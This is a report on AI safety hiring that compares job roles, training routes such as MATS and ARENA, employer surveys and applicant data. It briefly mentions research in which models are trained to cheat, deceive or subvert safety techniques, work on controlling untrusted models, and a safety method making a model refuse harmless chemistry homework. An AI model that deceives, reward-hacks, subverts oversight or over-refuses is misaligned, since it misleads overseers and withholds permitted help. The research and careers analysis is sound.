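# How the backgrounds of AI safety applicants differ from what employers need

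## What jobs exist in AI safety, and how do people reach them?

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In technical roles, researchers try to find out whether a model would deceive its users, pursue unintended aims or help somebody build a weapon, and develop training methods and safeguards against such behaviour. The rest is policy work on the rules and standards that governments and companies should adopt. The field is small but has grown quickly. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, counts a few dozen people working in it full time in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025.

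Far more people want these jobs than hold them, yet employers still struggle to fill posts. 80,000 Hours describes openings that draw hundreds of applicants, only a small fraction of whom have what the employer wants. One common explanation is that the applicants have the wrong background. Many are students or recent graduates, or come from mathematics, physics, philosophy, policy or general software engineering. Many technical employers, however, want people who can do empirical ML engineering (designing, coding, running and debugging experiments on machine-learning models) without much supervision. This explanation fits some posts much better than others, because the daily work varies a lot between jobs.

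### The employers

Most technical jobs are in companies, universities and independent non-profits, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have safety teams. Among the non-profits, METR assesses whether new AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and Redwood Research looks for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if its makers cannot trust it. University groups, such as those at Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon, usually have a professor who leads the research and also teaches.

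Governments have set up their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which gets access to some companies' models before release, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Researchers at policy groups like GovAI study how governments and companies should handle AI. In this report, "AI safety organisation" refers to all of these, including a safety team at a company that mostly does something else.

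### The work

Research scientists in AI safety spend most of their time on experiments with existing models. Suppose a team suspects that a model which learns to cheat on its training tasks will also behave badly elsewhere. To test this, a scientist takes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), trains it in a setting that rewards cheating, compares its behaviour on unrelated questions with that of an unmodified copy, and writes up the result. The Model Transparency team at the UK's AI Security Institute has done similar work. In the team's advert for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which has a deadline in June 2026, the scientist's duties include proposing, designing and analysing experiments and writing up the evidence in a report.

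Research engineers on the same team build the infrastructure for experiments. A model with a hundred billion parameters may not fit into one machine's memory, so the engineers have to spread the work over many processors. They also automate the runs and find out why a run failed. The institute treats scientist and engineer as ends of a spectrum and asks applicants which way they lean. It expects both to direct AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing code, and to check what the agents produce.

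Anthropic combines the jobs of research engineer and research scientist in one post, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, which pays $315,000 to $340,000 a year. The person hired might train language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques and test how well the models do it. Most offers at the AI Security Institute are between £65,000 and £145,000.

Software engineers work less directly on the research question than research engineers do. The AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* post covers work on Inspect, the institute's open-source program for testing models. An engineer might add a feature that lets a model under test write and run code safely, get a new open-weight model working on the institute's servers, or fix what breaks when a company changes its interface during a test. The post requires experience in production code, Python, communication and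 teamwork. Experience in machine-learning operations is desirable but not required, so the post is open to good general programmers, unlike the research engineer's.

Theorists need even less engineering. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, wants to explain mathematically why a neural network gives the outputs it does. Its researchers look for algorithms that calculate a network's average output from its internal structure, instead of running the network on many random inputs and taking the mean. Part of the job is to look for counterexamples on which a proposed algorithm fails. ARC takes newcomers through MATS, a large fellowship programme that pairs them with established researchers. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists basic ML engineering as an optional extra, and the mentors include people with a doctorate in set theory and a background in statistical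 physics. There are few such posts, though, and 80,000 Hours thinks most of the junior ones are probably in academia.

80,000 Hours also distinguishes contributors, who carry out research, from leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction. Leads program less but need more research taste, which is the ability to choose promising questions and to scope and prioritise research without constant guidance. The vast majority of leads have a PhD.

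A policy researcher's work is mostly writing memos for officials, reports and academic papers. Typical questions at GovAI are how a company should decide that a model is safe enough to release, and what part outside auditors should play in that decision. GovAI's *Research Fellow* describes a two-year post whose holder sets a research agenda, informs decision-makers and supervises junior colleagues. Past fellows came from computer science, political science, economics, philosophy and law, among other fields. Many people in policy do no research and instead lobby, work in government agencies or write a company's internal rules. Some public-sector posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about the field's hiring.

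Research managers help other people finish their research. At MATS, they mostly talk to fellows and mentors, comment on drafts and plan what each project still needs (*Research Manager*, 2026). At GovAI, the manager meets each of ten to fifteen fellows every week, grades applications and interviews candidates (*Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*). MATS asks for two to five years' experience, which can be in managing projects or people, in policy or in mentoring, and doesn't have to be technical.

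AI safety also has jobs outside research. Operations staff handle finance, hiring and events, fieldbuilders recruit and train newcomers, and grantmakers decide what a foundation will fund. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker, that there are only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide.

### The route in

Some people first encounter AI safety through a podcast, and others through a student group. Getting started is very easy. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), for instance, is an eight-week reading group with no work outside its weekly meetings.

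Others arrive through effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and working hours. It took shape around 2010, largely among Oxford philosophers who were comparing how much good different charities do. Many members later came to rank advanced AI among the world's most pressing problems, which made EA an early source of recruits and money for AI safety. 80,000 Hours grew out of the movement. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close ties to EA that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic funding. The movement's *Opportunities Board* lists AI safety training. None of the job adverts described above requires membership in the movement, though several ask for commitment to the hiring organisation's mission.

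An introductory course usually comes next. BlueDot Impact runs free ones online, and most of its students start with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour general course. The 30-hour *Technical AI Safety* course runs over six days or six weeks and alternates reading with two-hour discussions in groups of about eight. Students should know roughly how developers train a language model, which a two-hour primer covers. At this stage, people mostly need interest and some free evenings.

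Bootcamps ask more of applicants, and ML4Good, which runs week-long bootcamps in several parts of the world, looks for people who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. ARENA, a London bootcamp of about five weeks with about 30 places, is harder to get into and teaches the practical skills that research engineers use. After an optional week on neural networks, participants build and train a small language model, learn reinforcement learning (training by reward) and write tests of what models can do. They finish with a one-week project, preferably replicating a published paper. Applicants take a coding test and an interview. They need good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and the organisers ask how they expect to contribute to AI safety afterwards. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend, which in practice excludes people who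 can't go five weeks without a wage.

Fellowships, which are paid, mentored research placements lasting a few months, have become the default way for researchers to enter the field. The MATS fellowship that starts in January 2027 lasts twelve weeks and pays $6,400 a month, with up to $16,000 a month for computing on the technical tracks. According to *Applying to MATS*, fellows spend the early weeks choosing a project with their mentor and often rethinking it. They then revise the research plan as they work, and some stay for another six to twelve months.

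By this stage a record of research helps a great deal, so *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* places part-time, unpaid online programmes such as SPAR one step earlier, as a way to get a first strong result. It estimates the chance of admission at about 20% for people who apply to several SPAR projects, and about 5% for MATS. In policy, GovAI's three-month fellowships play the same role, with around 100 places a year for nearly 20,000 applications.

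Many fellowships also serve as long job interviews. Anthropic takes fellows for four months without requiring a PhD, publications or previous machine-learning experience, and over 35% of past fellows went on to join the company full time. ARC looks for fellows who might want to join its staff by September 2027. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 participants now work in the field. Part of that figure reflects selection rather than training, since MATS rejects nineteen in twenty applicants and a fair number of those it accepts would have entered the field anyway.

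The last step is getting a job. For research posts, the AI Security Institute's hiring process may include a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. The institute looks for good past work and some ability to set one's own research agenda. Completing a fellowship does not guarantee a job. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will complete training in 2026, which is a lot for a field that had somewhat more than 1,000 full-time workers in 2025.

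Some people skip steps. 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for contributor roles right away, and it has seen exceptional people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year. Others do a PhD, which takes four to six years. People who want to work in policy might study economics or political science, volunteer on a political campaign and apply for a policy fellowship.

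### Three kinds of mismatch

When people say that applicants do not fit the jobs, they may mean any of three things. Invented applicants help to keep them apart.

A mismatch of discipline means that an applicant studied a different field from the one the job requires. Marta, for example, has a doctorate in algebraic topology and ten years of published research. She has followed the alignment literature since 2021 and runs a reading group on it. She applies for a research engineer job but has never trained a neural network.

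Owen is too junior for the team he wants to join. He is 22, has just finished a degree in machine learning, organised his university's AI safety group and completed ARENA. He writes good code and knows the debates. But each of his projects lasted a few weeks, and somebody else chose the question. The team has nobody free to tell him what to try next. It is looking for an experienced hire, someone with several years of relevant work who needs little supervision. Another course would not give Owen that experience.

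Farida has trained speech-recognition models for nine years and leads a team of eight. She could run most of the experiments at a safety institute from her first week, but she lacks safety context. She cannot say why anyone would deliberately train a model to deceive, does not know who works on what in the field, and suspects that worries about AI safety are overblown. A month of reading would fill the gaps in her knowledge but might not change her mind, and an employer who wants people committed to the mission has no course that teaches commitment.

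Real applicants often have two of these problems at once, and they seldom learn from a rejection letter which one counted. The evidence is easy to misread for the same reason. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that employers filling senior operations posts mostly have to choose between "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". That choice, between people like Owen and Farida, concerns seniority and alignment rather than degree subject.

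Whether an applicant is suitable depends as much on the post as on the person. MATS requires its research managers to know the basic ideas of the field and share its aims, whereas the AI Security Institute treats familiarity with the alignment literature as a useful extra in a research scientist. Marta, a weak candidate for research engineer, would be a natural candidate for ARC with the same CV. Degree subjects alone therefore cannot show how many people in the applicant pool (everyone who applies, not just those who get in) are mismatched. One would also have to know which posts they applied for.

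## What do employers say they are looking for?

Since 2024, several groups have asked employers what they want in applicants. The answers are mostly consistent for technical research jobs, but they differ on which people are hardest to find. In one survey of the field's leaders, the list of scarce people does not include machine-learning engineers.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues, summarises 31 interviews they held for MATS in the winter and spring of 2024. Each interview lasted between half an hour and two hours. The interviewees were senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts, and they were promised anonymity. The summary sorts researchers into three types, and MATS still uses the names.

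Iterators run experiments on an existing research agenda. A good one predicts how an experiment will come out, learns from the result and has the next experiment ready when the computers are free. Connectors start new agendas by linking theoretical arguments about AI to experiments that somebody could run. One example is Paul Christiano, who founded ARC. Amplifiers understand research well enough to do it but are better at managing people and projects, or at communicating.

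Demand for each type varied with the employer. Safety teams at the large AI companies wanted Iterators first and Amplifiers next, because they had a long backlog of experiments to run and of questions to turn into experiments. Technical organisations with fewer than ten staff also put Iterators first, ahead of ML engineers. Most of these small groups had formed around one founder's idea and had little need for a second visionary. Organisations with ten to thirty staff ranked Amplifiers above Iterators, because founders can no longer manage everyone once there are around twenty employees. Academics mostly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than the companies did. Funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals on a few promising directions and fewer speculative new agendas, which yams and colleagues interpreted as further demand for Iterators. Yams and colleagues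 left governance organisations out of the ranking because they had too little data on them.

Meanwhile, many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes. This mismatch has little to do with degree subjects. Someone with a machine-learning doctorate who wanted to pursue their own grand theory would have been as hard to place as a philosopher with the same ambition.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, objected to the ranking, saying that the team's most important vacancy at the time was for managers and that it needed research engineers more than the summary suggested. One of the interviewers replied that each manager allows a team to hire five to ten more Iterators, so a team can need a manager most urgently and still hire far more Iterators. Many interviewees had asked for something like fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers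 and one or two Connectors. The later surveys are easy to misread if one confuses how many people an employer wants with how urgently it needs a particular hire.

### What had changed by the end of 2025

John Teichman of MATS repeated the interviews in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 people, typically team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers. They came from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. MATS chose these organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Teichman did all the interviews and analysis himself and concentrated on technical work. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

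Technical employers still wanted Iterators most, but they had become more selective. Because AI companies expected AI to take over much of an Iterator's work within a few years, they were looking for a cross between an Iterator and a Connector, or at least an Iterator with exceptional research taste. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Demand for Amplifiers had also grown, and now extended to people who could run projects across several organisations or turn technical findings into policy.

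Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, made a different forecast in a podcast interview around January 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He agreed that everyone still wanted to hire Iterators, but thought Amplifiers would probably overtake them within a year or two. He said hardly anyone hires Connectors, because the good ones are already well known and often run an organisation.

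I would not plan a career around either forecast. The predictions made by the people yams and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had no consistent direction, and MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up. The preference for Iterators is better supported because it appeared in both rounds.

### The person technical employers describe

Employers describe an Iterator as somebody who is not only a competent programmer but also works fast, handles large codebases, has research taste and needs little supervision. When the podcast's host described Iterators as essentially machine-learning engineers, Kidd corrected him to "scientists and engineers".

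Speed matters because researchers use the results of each experiment to choose the next. yams and colleagues propose using it to compare candidates. If two postdocs have spent equally long in academia, the one with many more papers of the same quality is the better Iterator. Similarly, if two people get the same score on a programming test, the one who finished sooner is better. The measure is crude, and it favours people who have had good computing resources and willing co-authors.

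A student project may be a few hundred lines that the student wrote last week, but a new hire at Anthropic or Google DeepMind has to change code that hundreds of colleagues wrote and depend on. Many capable developers risk being overwhelmed by it. MATS heard in 2025 that applicants also need to judge how long their code has to last, because a tool that the whole team will use for a year needs more care than a script for one afternoon's experiment. Some employers suggested that fellowships give people practice in a large shared codebase, with several engineers working on it at once.

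MATS calls research taste perhaps the most essential of the skills that employers find lacking, and the hardest to teach. Given ten feasible experiments, for example, a researcher with taste picks the two whose results would change what the team does next, and drops one of them if it stops being informative.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* puts the most emphasis on independence. It summarises talks with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications, whose organisations have fewer than fifty staff and can't match the salaries of large technology companies. The managers struggled most to find people who can lead work on their own and who care deeply about AI risk. A suitable engineer, for instance, can turn a vague request into a working system and help a junior colleague who is stuck on a bug. Applicants can show this ability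 through years of professional work or a few impressive projects, in or outside AI safety.

BlueDot names lack of context as the biggest barrier for capable newcomers and then recommends its own free course as a source of context, so it has an interest in that claim. But it gains nothing by reporting that employers want independence, because no short course can make people independent. MATS heard the same demand from a larger and more varied group, and attributes it to a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise beginners. Some of its interviewees added that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether a researcher is independent or only does well under close supervision.

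Only some of this profile depends on what a person studied. Marta, the topologist, would struggle with the codebase, and Owen would not be independent enough even though he has the right degree.

### Why AI companies separate research from production

At the leading AI companies, people who invent safety measures and people who build them into products have different jobs. For example, researchers who find a way to train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons need to show that the method works and understand why. Before the company can use the method in a product, engineers have to make sure that the model does not also refuse chemistry homework, write worse code, ignore instructions or get more facts wrong. MATS found that balancing one quality against others in this way defines the production job, and that nobody can study this balancing outside the companies.

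Production work also requires senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to acquire. The companies therefore fill these posts mostly with their own engineers, who already know the systems and standards. Someone finishing a fellowship has a better chance of getting a research job, especially if they specialise in an area such as testing language models or are strongly committed to the mission.

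When someone at an AI company complains that applicants are not good enough engineers, it matters which job they mean. If they mean production jobs, the complaint is probably true of almost every fellow, including those with machine-learning degrees, and a physicist can infer very little from it about their chances of joining a research team.

### Are ML engineers the hardest people to find?

In 2025 Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders whom they would hire in the coming years, how people could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find in applicants. Their *Survey results*, published that September, names four groups that employers struggle to hire, none of them ML engineers or other technical researchers: great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens with AI context. A chief of staff takes work off an executive,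 for example by running a hiring round or managing some of the staff.

The conflict with MATS arises partly because the questions differed. By Kidd's account, the 2024 interviewers asked employers what they needed, while Barnes and Todd asked what was hard to find. For example, an institute might want twenty Iterators and one chief of staff. It might fill the twenty posts within a few months but take a year to find the chief of staff. Its director would truthfully tell MATS that the institute needed Iterators and tell 80,000 Hours that a chief of staff was hard to find.

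However, Kidd also reports that hiring managers find it extremely hard to fill technical posts, even when they have the money and a clear need, because candidates fall short of their standard. Qualified technical candidates are scarce too, and wording can't fully explain why the list omits them.

The findings most likely differ because the respondents did. MATS spoke mainly to people close to technical teams. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) calls its respondents hiring managers in the title but describes them in the text as people running top organisations. A research lead may hardly notice the lack of a chief of staff, which the head of an organisation feels every day. The respondents' advice on training also suggests that they do a good deal of policy hiring. They mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship (a European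 programme for AI policy), MATS and GovAI's fellowships, in that order. Several said that a course or fellowship can provide enough AI context for talented people or those with one to three years of relevant experience, but Barnes notes that this does not apply to technical research posts.

An organisation's size probably matters as well. Chiefs of staff are Amplifiers, and organisations with ten to thirty staff ranked Amplifiers first in 2024. If many of the 38 leaders run organisations of about that size, the survey confirms MATS's ranking. Outsiders can't check this, because 80,000 Hours did not break the answers down by size or type of employer, or publish how many leaders named each group.

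Other sources also report a shortage of senior managers. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review* cites two surveys, its own and a grantmaker's, in which organisations struggled most to fill posts such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations and senior programme manager. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers are much harder to find than good researchers because fewer candidates are interested. However, in interviews for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026), which were mostly with fieldbuilding and governance organisations, a leader at a small, established research organisation said that operations hiring was not among its main problems. It had recently filled its gap through a referral.

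I think the sources disagree mostly because they asked different people different questions. The 80,000 Hours list is evidence against treating a shortage of good ML engineers as the whole field's main hiring problem, because leaders of a broader set of organisations named other kinds of people first. It does not show that good ML engineers are plentiful.

### What the adverts ask for

Job adverts can help check what people tell interviewers. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) counts the skill tags that 80,000 Hours attached to AI safety and security posts on its job board between March 2023 and March 2026. A post can have several tags. No tag corresponds exactly to empirical ML engineering, so the closest match is a post tagged with both research and software engineering.

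| Employer | Posts | Most common skills | Research and software engineering together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% | 17% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% | 16% |
| Non-profits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% | 10% |
| Academia | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% | 10% |
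| All posts on the board | 3,654 | Research 43%, policy 24%, software engineering 21% | 10% |

Only about one post in ten combines research with software engineering. The share is higher at AI companies, and in government it depends heavily on the UK's AI Security Institute, which accounts for 45 of the 60 such posts. This is consistent with the explanation that different types of employer have different needs. The adverts are also consistent with the demand for managers, since 52% of the 349 leadership posts are tagged as management and fewer than 9% as research.

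AI companies call for information security in almost half of their posts, but MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours don't list it among the main skill gaps they found. This may be because the interviewers didn't meet the people who hire for security teams.

The count has several weaknesses. 80,000 Hours tags only the most important skills and chooses which jobs to list. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* notes that policy posts increased after mid-2023, around the time 80,000 Hours moved AI policy to the top of its career rankings, so some of the growth may reflect its own choices. One advert can also stand for many hires. Applicants for Anthropic's alignment post pick from a list of teams, and Kidd says the alignment science group has been tripling in size every year. If ten small non-profits each advertise for one policy researcher and Anthropic hires thirty people through a single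 advert, policy will look ten times as important on the board.

The job adverts and the employer interviews seem to disagree about seniority. Most of the AI jobs that 80,000 Hours listed from 2023 to early 2025 were for people with one to nine years of experience, and fewer were for senior people. Yet employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with much longer careers, though those jobs may never reach a public job board. Entry-level jobs were also scarce, which fits what MATS and BlueDot heard about independence.

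Anthropic's alignment advert matches the interviews in most respects. It requires significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience of empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical AI safety. Pluses include having written papers and experience with complex shared codebases, reinforcement learning or language models. Candidates don't need formal credentials or every skill on the list. The company also wants people who prefer fast collaborative projects to long solo efforts, so independence in this role can't mean working alone. In another engineering advert, Anthropic looks for people who can turn ambiguous requirements into well-defined projects, much like BlueDot's description of a good engineer.

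A later copy of the alignment advert has the same requirements but a higher salary, $350,000 to $500,000. Anthropic may have raised the salary because few applicants qualify, or because rival companies are competing to hire the same engineers for work unrelated to safety.

### What interviews with hiring managers leave out

Hiring managers know whom they want but know little about the applicants they reject. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), which draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruiters, reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Estimates of the time a reviewer spends on each candidate ranged from thirty seconds to about five minutes. When a manager says that nobody suitable applied, that judgement partly reflects this quick screening.

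Some managers in the same interviews had no shortage of good candidates. One routinely saw at least twenty per round who appeared ready to advance. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that employers gave the organization's job board a median rating of 8 out of 10 as a source of applications in 2025, the same as in 2024, even though the board was sending them more weak candidates. These figures don't prove that employers had the right person among their applicants, but they suggest that the applicants weren't all weak.

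In February 2026, Barnes, who manages the job board, defended the employers' view in a reply to *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a forum post about why strong candidates fail to find jobs. He wrote that applicants often have great credentials but lack the context or particular skills a job requires. Several of the experienced professionals blamed vague criteria instead. A recruiter described having to screen people for taste and judgment with no shared definition of either. Employers' reports that taste is rare are hard to test if they can't say what it looks like in an application.

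Interviews also don't show whether the candidates employers prefer do the job better. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. To learn whether machine-learning graduates outperform physicists as Iterators, for example, an employer would have to hire both and compare their work after a year, and none of the interview studies included such a comparison.

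Existing employers are also poorly placed to judge the value of people who would found new organisations. A reader of the 2024 MATS findings remarked that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Most of the evidence also comes from the same few sources. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which Zurek also wrote, relies heavily on MATS and Kidd outside its section on grantmaking, and it found almost no public information on what governance organisations need.

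## Who actually applies?

Most of the public data on AI safety applicants come from training programmes. MATS has published how many people apply and how much education they have, but not what they studied. Surveys of the EA movement cover degree subjects, but many of its members have no plans to work on AI. ARENA and several fellowships mainly describe the people they accepted.

The people a program accepts can have very different backgrounds from the people who apply. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a fellowship, including 300 philosophy graduates and 50 people with machine learning PhDs. If the fellowship accepts 9 of the philosophy graduates and 18 of the machine learning PhDs, it will have twice as many machine learning PhDs as philosophy graduates, even though six times as many philosophy graduates applied.

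### Applicants to MATS

To plan its autumn 2026 selection round, MATS (2026) analysed the applications to five cohorts, from cohort 6 in 2024 to cohort 10 in summer 2026. One of the analysis's 31 short write-ups, dated 10 May 2026, is *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, which gives the size of the pool and the applicants' level of education.

| Cohort | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Sum of the shares |
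|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The write-ups are unsigned and are not on MATS's main website, but they draw on application records that only MATS would have. MATS's official page *Summer 2026* gives the same size for cohort 10, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

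The shares in the last row add up to only 75%. MATS left applicants with no recorded level of education out of the breakdown, which seems to have removed a quarter of the cohort 10 pool. This probably explains most of the apparent drop in doctorates. About 360 people with a doctoral level of education applied to cohort 9, but the table implies only about 180 for cohort 10, even though the pool had grown by 70%. Cohort 10 was the first with a centralised application review, so a new form may have recorded doctorates in a way that the analysis missed. The true doctoral share could be anywhere from 8% to 33%, depending on how many of the missing applicants had a doctoral level of education, and that range is too wide to show a trend.

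MATS's written conclusions also contradict its table. According to the text, the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree has grown and the doctoral share has shrunk modestly. But in the table, up to cohort 9, the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35% and the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28%. The numbers for cohorts 6 to 9 look sound, so it is better to rely on them than on the commentary.

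Those four cohorts were well educated. In cohort 9, 64% of applicants were at the master's or doctoral level. It isn't clear whether MATS counts doctoral students by the level they have reached or the one they are working toward, but either way undergraduates made up at most 37% of that cohort's applicants. These figures don't show how experienced applicants were, because the same category includes someone who finished a doctorate in history last month and someone who has published on neural networks for ten years.

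The applicant pool has grown mostly through new people. The winter cohorts, 7 and 9, each drew fewer applications than the summer cohort just before, so the fairest comparison is between summer cohorts, where applications nearly doubled in two years. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants to cohort 10 had applied before. The other 1,633 outnumber the entire pool of any earlier cohort in the table. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that the share of women among applicants who gave their gender rose from 24% in cohort 7 to 31% in cohort 10, but around four in ten applicants are missing from those figures.

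The 7,022 applications to the five cohorts came from fewer than 7,022 people, because some people reapplied. Adding up applications across programmes would overstate the number of people even more. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 21.5% of more than 600 former fellows had done more than one fellowship, and many others must have applied to several and got into one. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes an applicant who was rejected by the Astra fellowship, OpenAI's safety fellowship and eight of nine MATS research streams before the ninth accepted them. Ten programmes or teams could each have counted that person as a separate rejected applicant.

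### What the applicants wanted to do

MATS asked applicants to cohort 10 which research tracks interested them, and they could choose several. After removing duplicates, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 people:

| Track | Applicants who chose it | Share of the pool | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 76% | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 31% | 36 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 20% | 17 |
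| Technical governance | 373 | 17% | 20 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 13% | 6 |

The offers also overlap, because MATS made only 126 in total. Another error in the commentary is the claim that the compute infrastructure track had higher pass rates than the empirical track at most stages. The underlying table shows that the compute track's rates were lower at every stage.

Three-quarters of the pool wanted to do experiments, and only 520 people left the empirical track off their list. The complaint in 2024 was that too many applicants hoped to found their own research agendas while employers wanted people to run experiments. By 2026, most applicants to MATS were at least willing to do the work that technical employers need. But ticking a box takes no effort, and someone who has never trained a model can be just as interested in the empirical track as someone who trains models for a living.

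MATS is also mainly a technical programme. GovAI receives nearly 20,000 fellowship applications a year, more than five times as many as MATS received for cohorts 9 and 10 together. Some people surely apply more than once, but the typical applicant across AI safety may be somebody who wants to work on policy, for whom a lack of machine-learning experience matters much less.

### People who get in

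ARENA publishes a report on each of its bootcamps that gives more detail about occupations than the MATS table. The figures below describe participants, and ARENA made offers to roughly one applicant in ten.

| | ARENA 5.0 (spring 2025) | ARENA 6.0 (autumn 2025) | ARENA 7.0 (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, approximately | 350 | 280 | 370 |
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 29 |
| Had or were pursuing a technical doctorate | 11 | 7 | 7 |
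| Had a year or more as a software engineer | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Current undergraduates | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Skipped the optional week on neural networks | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Average self-rating in PyTorch at the start, out of 10 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

The groups can overlap, and some of the counts are rough. ARENA also lists ARENA 7.0 participants by occupation: seven software engineers, seven current or recent doctoral students, six full-time undergraduate or master's students, three AI safety researchers, a cybersecurity practitioner, a data scientist, an EA organiser and four others. These add up to 30, although the cohort had 29 people. The same report gives the number of applications for ARENA 5.0 as about 330 instead of 350.

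ARENA's cohorts differed in experience and age. The spring 2025 cohort included eight people who already did alignment research, as well as others from data science, pure mathematics, neuroscience and forecasting. The autumn cohort had more undergraduates. ARENA reported that its youngest member was an 18-year-old student and its oldest was a 53-year-old who had worked in software, management consulting and academia. By early 2026, most participants were between their mid-twenties and early thirties, and many were mid-career software engineers who wanted to move into AI safety. Each cohort had fewer than 30 people, so a few different admissions decisions could produce these differences, which are therefore weak evidence of any trend among applicants.

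The last two rows of the table are more relevant to the supposed mismatch. Participants could skip the first week if they thought they knew enough about deep learning, and only 15 of 84 did. Many of the others had doctorates or had programmed professionally, yet on average they rated themselves halfway up the scale in PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build and train neural networks. People can evidently be good programmers, have a technical education and care about AI safety without much practice in machine learning.

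ARENA, however, looks for good programmers with gaps that five weeks of teaching can fill, so an engineer who trains models every day would have little reason to attend. It also advertises mainly on the 80,000 Hours job board, in AI safety chat groups and to its own mailing list, which limits who hears about it. The ratings therefore can't show how much machine learning the rejected applicants knew, or how much the average applicant for a job knows.

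Fellowships publish similarly limited information about the people they accept. Anthropic reports that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, but doesn't say how many came from each. Of the 63 fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS, 48% were studying for a degree. *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, from the AI safety programme ERA, lists technical fellows including a former Google software engineer and a man who studied theoretical physics and then spent a decade as an investigative journalist. Cases like the journalist's show that unusual candidates can get in, but not how many similar candidates were rejected.

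### Philosophers and mathematicians

People often picture the typical applicant as a philosopher or mathematician who has read a lot about AI risk but never trained a model. Marta, the topologist, fits this picture well. The best evidence on how common such people are comes from the EA Survey, a questionnaire for people who identify with effective altruism.

In the 2019 EA Survey, 1,916 respondents reported the subjects they had studied, and could choose more than one. Computer science was the most common, followed by mathematics, while economics had risen to third and philosophy had dropped to fifth (Dullaghan, 2019, *EA Survey 2019 Series*). In 2018, philosophy was third, behind the same two subjects (Rethink Priorities, *EAS2018 Community Demographics and Characteristics*).

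Philosophy's fall in the ranking looks bigger than it was. In 2018 economics had only one response fewer than philosophy, so a tiny change could reverse their order, and Dullaghan suspects that the 2019 questionnaire reached a smaller share of philosophy students. The top two subjects were in the same order in both years, so their ranking is more informative. Most respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

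A second survey covered a group closer to the people who might work on AI safety. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, surveyed a selected group of people who were doing or considering work to protect the long-term future, in fields that included AI research, AI policy, other policy work and movement building. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reported that 68% had studied a scientific or technical subject, a category that included biology and computer science but not economics. Rose put the share among Harvard undergraduates in 2015 at about 45%. Of those surveyed, 39% had a doctorate or were working on one.

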